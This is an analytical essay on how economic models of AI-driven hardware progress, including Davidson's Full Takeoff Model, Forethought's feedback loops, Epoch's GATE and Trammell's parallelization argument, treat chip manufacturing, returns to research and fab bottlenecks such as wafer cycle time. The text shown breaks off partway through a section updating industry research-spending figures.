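# Assumptions about AI in chip manufacturing in models of AI-driven hardware progress

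## How chips are made and how AI could speed their improvement

Several economic models of artificial intelligence contain a feedback loop involving computer chips. AI does part of the research that makes chips better or cheaper, the improved chips run more AI or more capable AI, and that AI does a larger part of the next round of research. The speed of the loop depends partly on software and chip design, where most of the work already happens on computers. It also depends on how quickly AI could improve the manufacturing processes that turn silicon into working chips, and how quickly the industry could build the factories and tools to carry out those processes. The models usually represent all of this with a few numbers.

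Models of AI-driven hardware progress commonly measure it in FLOP per dollar, the number of computing operations that a dollar buys. Chipmakers can raise this number by arranging circuits better, packing more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area, or producing fewer faulty chips. AI might speed up one of these improvements a great deal and another very little. To see why, it helps to follow a piece of silicon through the factory.

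### A wafer's path through a fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin polished discs usually made of silicon. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the basic cycle. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a layer that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, called a reticle or mask, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the photoresist. The light chemically changes the photoresist it hits. The fab washes part of the photoresist away and uses gases or chemical baths to etch the pattern into the film. To form transistors, it may then fire ions into parts of the wafer to change how well those parts conduct electricity. The fab cleans and measures the wafer between steps, then repeats the cycle for the next layer.

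A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools that print the layers with the smallest features. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print the less demanding layers.

Optical and chemical effects distort features this small as they are printed on the wafer, so engineers deform the pattern on the mask to cancel the distortions and produce the intended shape. Calculating this deformation is called computational lithography. Unlike most steps in chip manufacturing, it is done on computers, apart from the test wafers that supply some of the data.

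The number of steps in the whole sequence depends on the chip and on what counts as a step. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in a report for the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, put it at 400 to 1,400, while Li writes of thousands. Varas and colleagues also report that the cycle time, the calendar time from a wafer's first step to its last, averaged about 12 weeks and was 14–20 weeks for advanced processes.

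*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides those weeks, the wafer's cycle time, into processing, waiting and transport. Wafers wait because they return to the same kinds of tool for layer after layer and can queue behind other wafers each time. Better scheduling could shorten the queues without any new physics or chemistry. Cutting cycle time by 5–10% can save a fab tens of millions of dollars a year, according to research cited in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026). Processing time is harder to reduce, because the materials and the machine limit how fast a film can grow or an etch can proceed, and a faster recipe may give worse results.

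When the last layer is done, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, a few dozen if they are large and thousands if they are small. Packaging attaches each chip to a base that carries its signals and adds a cover that protects it and draws off heat. Testing screens out chips that don't work. The share that do work, called the yield, is usually low at first with a new process. An error at one step can ruin a chip but become detectable only hundreds of steps later, and some faults can't be found until the finished chip is tested. An engineer who changes an early step may therefore wait weeks or months for the full result.

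### Four kinds of work

"Hardware research" covers at least four different things the industry does to get more computing for its money, and they use people, machines and time in different proportions.

Chip designers decide which circuits a chip contains and how they connect. Nvidia designs chips and owns no fabs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Intel and Samsung do both. Design is slow and expensive. Varas and colleagues estimate that a new flagship smartphone processor can take hundreds of engineers several years and cost more than $1 billion. But engineers do nearly all of this work in software, and they can simulate a circuit many times before anyone makes it.

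Process development means working out the sequence of steps needed to manufacture chips at a new process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "3 nm". The number once referred to the size of part of a transistor but is now only a label. Chipmakers share this work with the companies that supply their tools and materials, and the research behind it can start many years before production. Varas and colleagues estimate that a new approach typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from a research paper to large-scale manufacturing. EUV lithography took almost four decades to get from early demonstrations into fabs.

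The next stage is the yield ramp, when the process already makes some working chips and the fab works to raise its yield from low to high and stable. Engineers run wafers, measure them, look for the cause of the failures, change something and run more wafers. Each round is called a learning cycle. The cost of each working chip falls because fewer chips are wasted, though the product's design may not change.

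Expansion means building more fabs and more of the tools used in them, which adds capacity even without new discoveries. A state-of-the-art fab cost roughly $5 billion to $20 billion in 2021. Chipmaking also uses more than 50 classes of specialised equipment, so a chipmaker that wants to grow needs many suppliers to grow too.

In 2019, chip design accounted for 53% of the semiconductor industry's spending on research and development and 13% of its capital spending, according to Varas and colleagues. Wafer fabrication accounted for 13% of the research spending and 64% of the capital spending, and equipment makers for another 9% of the research spending. If "hardware research" is measured by adding up the industry's research spending, about half of the total is therefore design. These shares do not measure how much each activity improved FLOP per dollar, and a dollar of process research may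 well have bought more or less improvement than a dollar of design.

### Where AI could help, and by how much

AI has many possible uses inside a fab. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, sees room for improvement in production scheduling, measurement, process control, inspection, keeping equipment running, and learning what limits yield. Some of these are problems of analysis, where the fab has more data than its engineers can study, and others are problems of coordination.

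Speeding up one step of chipmaking may not speed up the whole process. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported that certain mask calculations ran 40 to 60 times faster on new computing systems. Wang points out that this removed a bottleneck adjacent to manufacturing but did not speed up lithography machines or wafer processing. Wang also cites an industry analysis that associates AI with 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected applications inside the fab. Even that gain may not get a particular chip delivered sooner, because if the improved tool was not the one holding wafers up, they reach the next queue earlier and wait there.

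A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose that stage *i* of a project takes a share *w* of the original time, that AI makes that stage *s* times faster, and that checking and managing the AI's work adds overhead *h*. If the stages follow one another, then

new time ÷ old time = *h* + Σ (*wᵢ* ÷ *sᵢ*).

Wang applies this to a custom chip, from specification to tested device, using illustrative numbers. In the most favourable scenario, specification and circuit writing go 8 times faster, verification 4 times, physical design checks 1.75 times and testing of the finished chip 1.5 times, while fabrication speeds up by only 10%. The whole project then goes about twice as fast. By the same arithmetic, fabrication grows from 20% of the schedule to about 36%, so further speedups in design would save less and less time.

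Process development has the same structure, and the problem is probably worse there because a team working on a new node runs its experiments on wafers, which it sends through the fab again and again. A chip designer may use the fab only once or twice.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most explicit breakdown of the feedback between AI and its inputs. It distinguishes three loops that could sharply speed up AI progress once AI systems can build better AI systems.

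In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other methods. It would automate the jobs of AI researchers, and the main delay is the time needed to train a new model, which Forethought estimated at about three months.

In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips while the number of factories stays the same. AI would take over all the cognitive work (work that someone could do at a computer) in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and build up a stock of the new chips, which takes many months.

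In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips. Their work includes mining and transporting raw materials and building and operating fabs. The loop has a delay of years because it requires building fabs.

Forethought expects automation to arrive in that order. Besides the delays, it gives three reasons why chip technology should trail software: much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in companies outside the AI industry, the tasks are more varied, and hardware experiments must be done physically.

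That last reason fits poorly with the definition. Forethought calls chip technology "virtual" because the loop includes only cognitive work. The label is consistent with that, but an AI that did all the thinking in a process research team would still have to wait for the wafers. Such waits hold up Nvidia's engineers much less than TSMC's or ASML's, yet the chip technology loop groups all of them together. Manufacturing is divided between two loops, with process and tool research in chip technology and building and running fabs in chip production.

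| Activity | Who does it | What it improves | Loop in Forethought's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Computing from each chip | Chip technology |
| Process development | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, with toolmakers such as ASML | What a fab can make | Chip technology |
| Yield ramp | Engineers in the fab | Working chips from each wafer | Unclear |
| Expansion | Chipmakers, builders, toolmakers | Wafers the industry can process | Chip production |

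The yield ramp doesn't fit neatly into either chip loop. Most of the thinking is the kind of research that belongs to chip technology, but the work takes place in an operating factory and results in more working chips.

Forethought recognises some of this in an appendix, where it calls the choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". A fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay, but an improved EUV machine cannot print anything until ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. Forethought argues that the slow parts need not limit the overall pace, because the quick parts come first, the better AI that results finds ways to shorten the remaining delays, and many slow parts contribute little to progress anyway. This reply is reasonable for basic materials science, which is Forethought's own example, but weaker for tools, because the same appendix lists ASML's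 research among the larger drivers of progress in chip technology.

### The models and what they are for

The oldest relevant model is the Full Takeoff Model, presented in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It estimates how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. The model calculates FLOP per dollar from spending on hardware research, reserves a fixed share of research tasks for machines and equipment, and includes a delay before new research reaches the best chips. Forethought's papers mainly analyse which feedback loops could sustain an acceleration, rather than simulating one. A companion piece discusses each loop in words and draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI,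 traces the effects of automation on the whole economy. In it, a planner divides investment among computing capital (chips, fabs and data centres), research and other uses, and pays extra costs for expanding capacity quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, in order to find a general condition under which growth keeps accelerating.

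None of these models simulates a fab, and none needs to for its purpose. But each still depends on assumptions, stated or implied, about how manufacturing responds when cognitive labour becomes abundant. How much does a process improve when the research effort behind it doubles, and is this the same for chip design? How much of that effort has to consist of experiments on real wafers and tools? How long does a learning cycle take, and how much can an AI learn from each one? Once a better process works in the laboratory, how long does it take to supply customers with chips in volume? How fast can the industry add fabs and the tools to fill them?

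A correct assumption about one part of chipmaking can make a mistake about another harder to notice. For example, AI that learned twice as much from every wafer would shorten process development and the yield ramp, perhaps by a lot, but the fab would still need EUV tools from ASML.

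## How growth models turn research effort into better chips

Economists usually model research as getting harder as a field advances. The easy discoveries come first and later ones take more people and money, so a field keeps its pace only if its research effort keeps growing. The main models of AI-driven hardware progress apply this idea to computer chips. Most of them summarize the whole industry's experience, from circuit design to lithography, in a single number called the returns to hardware research, or *r*.

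### The rule and its threshold

Davidson defines *r* in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the long write-up of the Full Takeoff Model. Each time cumulative research input doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles *r* times. Cumulative input means all the research the industry has ever done, rather than this year's. If *R* is that total and *H* is FLOP per dollar, then

H ∝ R^r, so growth of H = r × growth of R.

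When *r* is 5, doubling total research effort makes FLOP per dollar 32 times higher. Ideas still get harder to find, because each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. That is 14% more effort when *r* is 5.2, and twice as much when *r* is 1.

While people do the research, *r* describes only how much their effort improves chips. Once AI does it, better chips can run more AI researchers, who then improve chips further. Davidson illustrates this with an example about software that also applies to chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research. Doubling it again takes twice as much work. If *r* is 1, the improved technology runs 2,000 researchers on the same budget, and they also need a year. If *r* is 2, it runs 4,000, and they need six months. If *r* is 0.5, it runs about 1,400, and they need 17 months. Progress therefore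 speeds up by itself when *r* is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that, above this threshold, each doubling of research effort more than pays for the next.

Chip research also needs equipment, materials and test wafers, and adding AI researchers does not supply them. Davidson therefore gives physical capital a weight α and cognitive labour the remaining 1 − α. If the equipment stays the same, twice as many AI researchers then produce 2^(1−α) times as much research, or about 1.6 times as much when α is 0.3. After one doubling of cumulative research, FLOP per dollar has risen by a factor of 2^r, the number of AI researchers has risen with it, and annual research has risen by 2^(r(1−α)). The next doubling needs twice the work, so it comes sooner than the last only if

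r × (1 − α) > 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition, in which the product of three terms must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of those capabilities to better technology. Labour accounts for only a fraction of research tasks, so AI can make people much faster at their own tasks while raising total research by much less. The difference between these two gains could be large in a fab, where a team may wait weeks for a wafer.

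A loop can meet this condition and still be slow, because the condition only requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. It doesn't limit how long the first doubling takes or how long new chips take to replace old ones. The acceleration also ends eventually, because returns fall as a technology nears its physical limits.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson takes 5.2 as the central estimate of *r*. FLOP per dollar in graphics processors grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year, and 5.2 is the ratio of these growth rates. Other periods give values between 4.3 and 7.1. The spending figures include equipment makers as well as chip companies, so the estimate is an average over design, process development and toolmaking. In the model, *r* falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits.

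A second equation gives the research input for each year:

I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

Here *I* is the year's research input, *K* is the physical capital used in hardware research, and *L* is the number of human researchers. *C* is the computing power that runs AI researchers, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and *f* is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. The AI term drops out when *f* is 0, and the human term drops out when *f* is 1. The exponents always add up to 1, so doubling *K*, *L* and *C* doubles *I*.

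Davidson sets α, the share of research costs that goes to physical capital, at 0.3, based on data for research and development in general, not chips. Labour's share in those data is about 65%, or as much as 90% if some categories count as labour. The equation has no term for physical work by people. Davidson advises counting such work as capital, so a technician who loads wafers into a test tool belongs in *K* with the tool.

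The equation is a Cobb–Douglas function, so it assumes that fabs can always make up for a shortage of one input with enough of another. If AI does all the cognitive work and the amount of AI increases a thousandfold, annual research rises about 126-fold (1,000^0.7), even with the same equipment and supply of test wafers. Davidson presents this as a simplified version that leaves out some bottlenecks, and the full simulation can make scarce inputs limit research more.

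To see when AI starts to matter, it helps to turn the equation into growth rates, which combine as a weighted sum:

growth of I = α × growth of K + (1−α)(1−f) × growth of L + (1−α)f × growth of C.

Davidson guesses that once investors and governments recognise AI's potential, human and other non-AI inputs to hardware research would grow by 17% a year. The computing power available to AI, adjusted for algorithms, might grow by 100% a year. AI's contribution is then 0.7 × *f* × 100%, where *f* is the fraction of cognitive tasks AI has automated. When *f* is 0.25, AI contributes 17.5%, slightly more than the 17% growth in non-AI inputs.

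This comparison slightly overstates people's contribution, which shrinks as AI automates more tasks. At an *f* of 0.25, people and equipment growing at 17% add about 14 percentage points, and total research input grows by about 31.5% a year. After correcting for this, AI's contribution matches that of people and equipment when it has automated 21% of tasks. Bottlenecks raise this threshold, and so would a larger role for experiments. If equipment and experiments had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3, AI's contribution would not reach 17% until it had automated about 43% of tasks.

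The 17% growth rate is a judgement based on loose precedents. American defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, research spending grew by 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% at ASML. Davidson puts the growth at TSMC, the only one of the three whose business is running fabs, at 4–5%, and adds that its capital costs were rising much faster. In the model, the growth continues until hardware research reaches 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year, some 35 times the roughly $70 billion the industry was spending.

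With α at 0.3 and *r* at 5.2, the product in the acceleration condition is 3.6, well above 1. If new chips came into use immediately and the budget and equipment stayed fixed, each doubling of FLOP per dollar would take about 30% less time than the last. The condition would still hold if α, the physical capital share, were as high as 0.8. The exact value of α therefore matters little to whether progress accelerates, provided that *r* is about 5 and that thought can replace experiments as smoothly as the equation allows.

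Davidson also doubts that one total for "hardware research" suits every time horizon. In the short run, much of the progress may come from specialising chips for AI on existing nodes, and research on this is a small part of the industry's spending. In the long run, entirely new kinds of computing may depend on materials science and electronics research that the total leaves out. The model might therefore underestimate progress at first and overestimate it later. The difference matters for manufacturing because new kinds of computing would almost certainly need new processes, unlike specialised chips on existing nodes.

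### Why faster spending takes years to matter

If cumulative research grew by 17% a year, an *r* of 5.2 would make FLOP per dollar grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. (Davidson compounds growth continuously.) But the 17% is a forecast for annual research, and cumulative research takes a long time to reach that growth rate.

Suppose annual research has grown by 5% a year for decades, so the industry has accumulated 20 times its current annual effort. In the first year of faster growth, it adds a little more than one-twentieth to that total, almost the same as it would have added at the old growth rate. The table shows the calculation from the point when annual research begins to grow by 17% a year.

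| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar (r = 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 12% | 61% |
| 15 | 14% | 74% |

Davidson therefore expects FLOP per dollar to take more than ten years to reach the new growth rate. This lag would occur even if every discovery reached customers the same day. Manufacturing delays, such as building fabs or waiting for wafers, would add to it.

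If annual research suddenly doubled, cumulative research would immediately grow by 10% a year instead of 5%, and hardware would improve twice as fast. Davidson worries that the model is too conservative because its spending grows faster after investors take notice but does not jump. AI could also cause a jump in research, because a company with a trained AI model and enough chips can quickly start running a very large number of AI researchers. In the equations, a tenfold jump in annual research makes hardware improve ten times as fast from the first day. A process development team would struggle to do that, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time its wafers spend in the fab.

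### Forethought's estimate for chip technology

In a March 2025 note labelled as rough, Forethought asks whether the chip technology loop could keep AI progress accelerating after AI has automated the work. The note gives four successive estimates of *r*.

| Step | r | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all research inputs | about 5 | Davidson's 2023 report |
| Keep only cognitive labour | about 3 | Assumes that human thought makes up 60% of inputs |
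| Count better AI as well as more AI | about 6 | Better chips also train more capable models |
| Allow for falling returns | about 4 | The easy improvements go first |

Forethought then lowers *r* further, by an unspecified amount, in deference to experts who think current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. It concludes that *r* is still "comfortably above 1" and puts the chance that the loop drives accelerating progress at very roughly 65%. The estimate does not account for regulation and other human obstacles.

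Forethought's only evidence for the starting value of 5 is Davidson's 2023 estimate, and the whole chain depends on it because the later steps only multiply or reduce that value. The 60% is also an assumption, slightly lower than the 70% Davidson uses for the same quantity.

The step from 3 to 6 concerns what better chips do for AI, while the other steps concern what research does for chips. Doubling FLOP per dollar lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and also train a better model, which may make each researcher more productive. In Davidson's equations, more computing power raises *C*, and larger training runs raise *f*, the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Forethought includes both effects in *r*. The doubling from 3 to 6 seems reasonable for work that improves with intelligence, such as laying out a circuit or interpreting measurements. A more capable AI might also choose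 better experiments and need fewer of them, but it could not make a given experiment run faster.

The conclusion can hold despite large errors in individual steps. If the other steps are right, the opening estimate could fall from 5 to 1.25 before the final figure dropped below 1, or to 2.5 without the doubling for better models. The cognitive share could likewise fall from 60% to 15%, or to 30% without the doubling. Forethought does not calculate the 65% from the 4. The 65% may look low given this margin, but the gap makes more sense as doubt about the whole method, including whether a return from the past will apply to a research force made up of AI.

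The margin is comfortable only if a single return to research effort applies to all of chip technology. Forethought says that better AI "straightforwardly" leads to better chip technology. This is nearly true for Nvidia's designers, but for TSMC and ASML it depends on whether the 40% of research inputs that are not human thought can limit the gains from increasing the other 60%.

### Hardware research in GATE

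Epoch AI gives hardware research a different-looking equation in *GATE*:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

*H* is again FLOP per dollar, measured as the operations a dollar of hardware can perform in a year, but *I* is now annual research spending in dollars. The parameter λ, set at 0.14, determines how strongly this year's spending affects this year's progress. The parameter φ, set at 0.0769, determines how much past progress slows further progress by making improvements harder to find. Epoch chooses the constant θ so that FLOP per dollar initially grows by 27.5% a year. A further factor slows progress as hardware approaches a maximum efficiency, and it equals one half when FLOP per dollar has completed half the doublings needed to reach that maximum.

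GATE's 0.14 and Davidson's 5.2 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Epoch is 37 times as pessimistic about chip research. In GATE, doubling annual spending multiplies the current pace of progress by 2^0.14, or about 1.10, so growth of 27.5% a year becomes about 30%. Davidson's *r* is a long-run measure of how many times FLOP per dollar doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

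The conversion uses both of GATE's parameters. Progress keeps a constant pace only if rising spending exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which requires

λ × growth of spending = φ × growth of H.

FLOP per dollar then grows λ ÷ φ times as fast as spending. With Epoch's values, the ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.0769, or about 1.8. This ratio is GATE's equivalent of *r* and is about a third of Davidson's value.

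Epoch's appendix shows where the gap comes from. λ starts from an estimate of 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish, a chess program, which had by far the best data. Epoch multiplies this by 0.35, to account for how much extra research labour extra money buys, and gets 0.14. For φ, it divides the original 0.4 by 5.2, citing Davidson's 2023 estimate. The factor of 0.35 is therefore applied to λ but not to φ, which lowers the long-run return from 5.2 to 1.8. But Davidson had measured research input in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the 5.2 was already a return to money. On that reading, GATE's default return for hardware is lower than its source supports.

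GATE's long-run return comes from the same graphics-processor data that the other two models use, and its short-run response to spending comes from a chess program. Neither number is based on manufacturing experience. Epoch allows for φ to be about ten times higher or lower.

The starting figure of $100 billion a year for hardware research is also an approximation. Epoch begins with Intel's research spending of $17.5 billion in 2022, from a list that also gives $5.5 billion for TSMC and $3.4 billion for ASML. It then assumes about 100 significant firms, with the second spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. Epoch rounds up the total of about $90 billion and allows for a tenfold error in either direction. An error in the total would not change the starting speed of progress, because θ adjusts to match it, but it would affect how much the world could afford to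 multiply the spending.

In practice, GATE differs most from the Full Takeoff Model in how it responds to a sudden increase in research effort. In the simple version of Davidson's equations, ten times as much annual research makes progress ten times as fast, while in GATE ten times the spending makes it only 38% faster (10^0.14 = 1.38). To make hardware improve ten times as fast from its starting point, the planner in GATE would have to spend about 14 million times as much, far more than the whole world economy produces. Davidson discusses the same effect under its usual name, "stepping on toes", which means that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work. Historical data mainly fix the combined long-run return, so a model can assume a large stepping-on-toes effect or none and still fit the past. The choice matters for manufacturing because AI would increase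 research effort much more abruptly than the industry ever has.

GATE has no separate terms for people, AI researchers or laboratory equipment. Epoch uses total spending to avoid tracking them, and suggests that users who expect human bottlenecks can lower λ. AI therefore speeds up chip research in GATE only by making the economy richer and better chips more valuable. An AI that became very good at finding the causes of low yield would not directly affect the equation.

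### Several loops at once

Chip research can help progress accelerate even if its own *r* is below 1. Forethought adds the *r* values of the feedback loops and checks whether the total exceeds 1, because the supply of AI researchers depends on FLOP per dollar multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a doubling of cumulative research brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and, after allowing for equipment, 0.5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Neither loop could accelerate by itself, but together they give 1.2 doublings in the supply of AI researchers, which exceeds the threshold of 1.

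On this basis, Forethought raises its estimate from 65% for chip technology alone to 75% when software is included, and to about 90% when chip production is included too. It also warns that the returns are likely to rise and fall together. If extra intelligence adds little to research, perhaps because experiments already limit its speed, every loop is weaker.

Davidson and colleagues generalise the idea in their 2026 network model, which has two feedback loops. Progress or automation in one research sector helps the others (the technological loop), and higher output funds more research (the economic loop). Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

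Manufacturing can more easily meet the condition for acceleration across a network of sectors than the test for a single feedback loop. Process research could have a return too low to sustain acceleration on its own and still benefit from better software, better simulation and a larger economy, while its own smaller improvements help the other sectors. In one simple simulation, explosive growth requires full automation of software research but only 5% automation elsewhere. The same study finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Automating tasks that quickly is the difficult part for chipmaking. AI can take over the analysis of a failed wafer quite soon after it learns how, but the remaining tasks in process research would increasingly be those that require a tool, a wafer and some weeks in the fab.

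### Whether more researchers can always help

In all of these models, adding research input can speed up progress without an upper limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible because two teams that do the same research produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

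The main example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests in parallel. Without one, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time these successive steps take.

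Trammell therefore adds a new quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Either the supply of researchers or the technology for using them at once limits effective research, whichever is scarcer. The effect of automation then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the conclusions of the standard models hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth explodes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

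The argument weakens any inference from a historical *r*. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so historical data mostly show what happens when a scarce input increases somewhat. In Davidson's data for graphics processors, cumulative research grew by about 5% a year, which reveals little about what would happen if the number of researchers rose a hundredfold in a year. A technology that has improved more slowly than its research inputs will still not explode in Trammell's model. If it has improved faster, as chips have, the outcome also depends on how quickly research can become more parallel, which hardly anyone has studied.

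Trammell's main subject is AI research, but the objection seems stronger for manufacturing. To estimate how long hardware would take to double once AI does all the cognitive work, Davidson divides the researcher-years required by the number of AI researchers. If the doubling needs 1 million researcher-years and 2 million AIs are available, it takes six months, though Davidson adds that limited physical capital could make it slower. According to Varas and colleagues, a wafer in an advanced process spends 14–20 weeks in the fab. Six months is therefore enough to finish one batch, learn from it, and get partway through a second. The AIs could run many variants side by side, and could test short sequences of steps separately in much less time. But even 2 billion AIs could use the lessons of a finished wafer only once in that time.

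Trammell makes several good replies to the concern about limits on parallel work. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. Each AI can also become more intelligent even if the number of AIs stays the same. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and presents the limits on parallel work as a missing parameter rather than proof that an explosion is impossible.

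The reply about intelligence is probably the best one for fabs. Better judgement about which experiment to run next would reduce the number of rounds a new process needs, and better simulation would move some rounds out of the fab. The reply about coordination is weaker, because members of a process team wait longer for wafers than for one another. How far AI could reduce the number of rounds depends on physics, measurement and simulation, and can't be determined from the value of *r*.

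### Assumptions about manufacturing in each model

The right-hand column below lists what each model's structure implies about fabs, whether or not its developers intended to make that claim.

| Model | Explicit assumptions | Implicit assumptions about manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | *r* is 5.2 and falls near physical limits. Physical capital has a weight of 0.3. New chips take time to manufacture, with an optional lag before production starts. AI concentrates on hardware research but not on building fabs. | Process research pays as well as chip design. More thought can make up for a fixed supply of tools and test wafers. Many researchers for a short time achieve as much as a few for a long time. |
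| Forethought, chip technology loop | *r* is about 5 before adjustment and about 4 after it. Cognitive labour makes up 60% of research inputs. Chip technology consists of cognitive work. | One return covers Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The physical 40% of research slows progress but never stops thought from helping. More capable AI is as useful in process research as in design. |
| *GATE* | Research spending drives progress, starting at $100 billion a year, with λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.0769. Efficiency has a ceiling. Expanding computing capacity quickly costs steeply more. | AI speeds up process research only through money. A dollar has the same effect on lithography as on circuit design. Shortages of fabs and tools show up as higher costs, not as a fixed wait. |
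| Davidson and colleagues | Research sectors make one another more productive, and output pays for more research. The simulation automates all software research and 5% of work elsewhere. | Explosive growth needs little automation of chip research. Bottlenecks in fabs give way if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. |

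## Whether past returns to chip research hold for manufacturing processes

The Full Takeoff Model, Forethought's estimate and *GATE* all use the return to chip research from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. This return, *r*, is the ratio of two yearly growth rates, and its value depends on the period measured.

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
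| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

The models use the last row because graphics processors (GPUs) do most AI computing. No row separates manufacturing from design. If designers achieved most of the gains, process research could have a much lower *r* even if the whole industry has an *r* of 5.

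### What the estimate measures

The spending data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an economic study of whether research is becoming less productive, which gathered the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. The study examined Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so a unit of effort contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers. Davidson instead adjusts the budgets for inflation, extends them beyond 2015, and replaces transistor counts with FLOP per dollar.

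*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the same study as evidence that chip research does not sustain its own growth. With a fixed number of researchers, a 1% rise in the level of technology raises the flow of further improvements by less than 1%. An *r* of 5.2 is compatible with this, since in the simplest version of the model it corresponds to a rise of about 0.8% (1 − 1/5.2). Progress can still accelerate once better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers.

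Davidson's input series may already be weighted towards manufacturing. It uses Bloom and colleagues' "narrow" research budgets, which count each firm's spending in proportion to the share of its patents in class H01L. That class covers semiconductor devices and ways of making them, while many patents on processor design belong to other classes. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so by then the series left out most of Intel's budget. FLOP per dollar, however, includes all the gains from chip design.

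The growth rate of research effort depends heavily on the series used. It was 4.8% a year on the narrow measure, 6.8% on the study's main measure, and 13.6% for Intel alone. Raising Davidson's input growth by the same proportion as the increase from the narrow measure to the main one would lower the long-run *r* from 6.7 to about 4.7.

The blog Nintil objects to pooling these companies. Intel spends far more than any other firm in the data, and the pool puts TSMC together with Broadcom and Analog Devices, which Nintil doubts ever had a chip on the Moore's law chart. Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. That would matter for a forecast because AI researchers would not necessarily have Intel's problems.

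For the table's first three rows, Davidson measured output as FLOP per dollar at only three dates (1970, 2008 and 2018), using figures from an earlier forecast. If the 2008 figure is double the true value, *r* for the following decade is 5.5 instead of 4.3, and about half of the apparent fall in returns disappears. The GPU row is based on many more chips, which is a good reason to prefer it.

### Bringing the figures up to date

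More recent data allow a rough update. The market researcher IC Insights put the chip industry's research spending at $56.0 billion in 2014 (Design & Reuse, *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014*, 2015) and $71.4 billion in 2021 (Evertiq, *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021*, 2022). TechSpot reports that the 20 largest companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024. This was about 96% of the industry's total (Particle.news, *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings*), so the total was about $103 billion.

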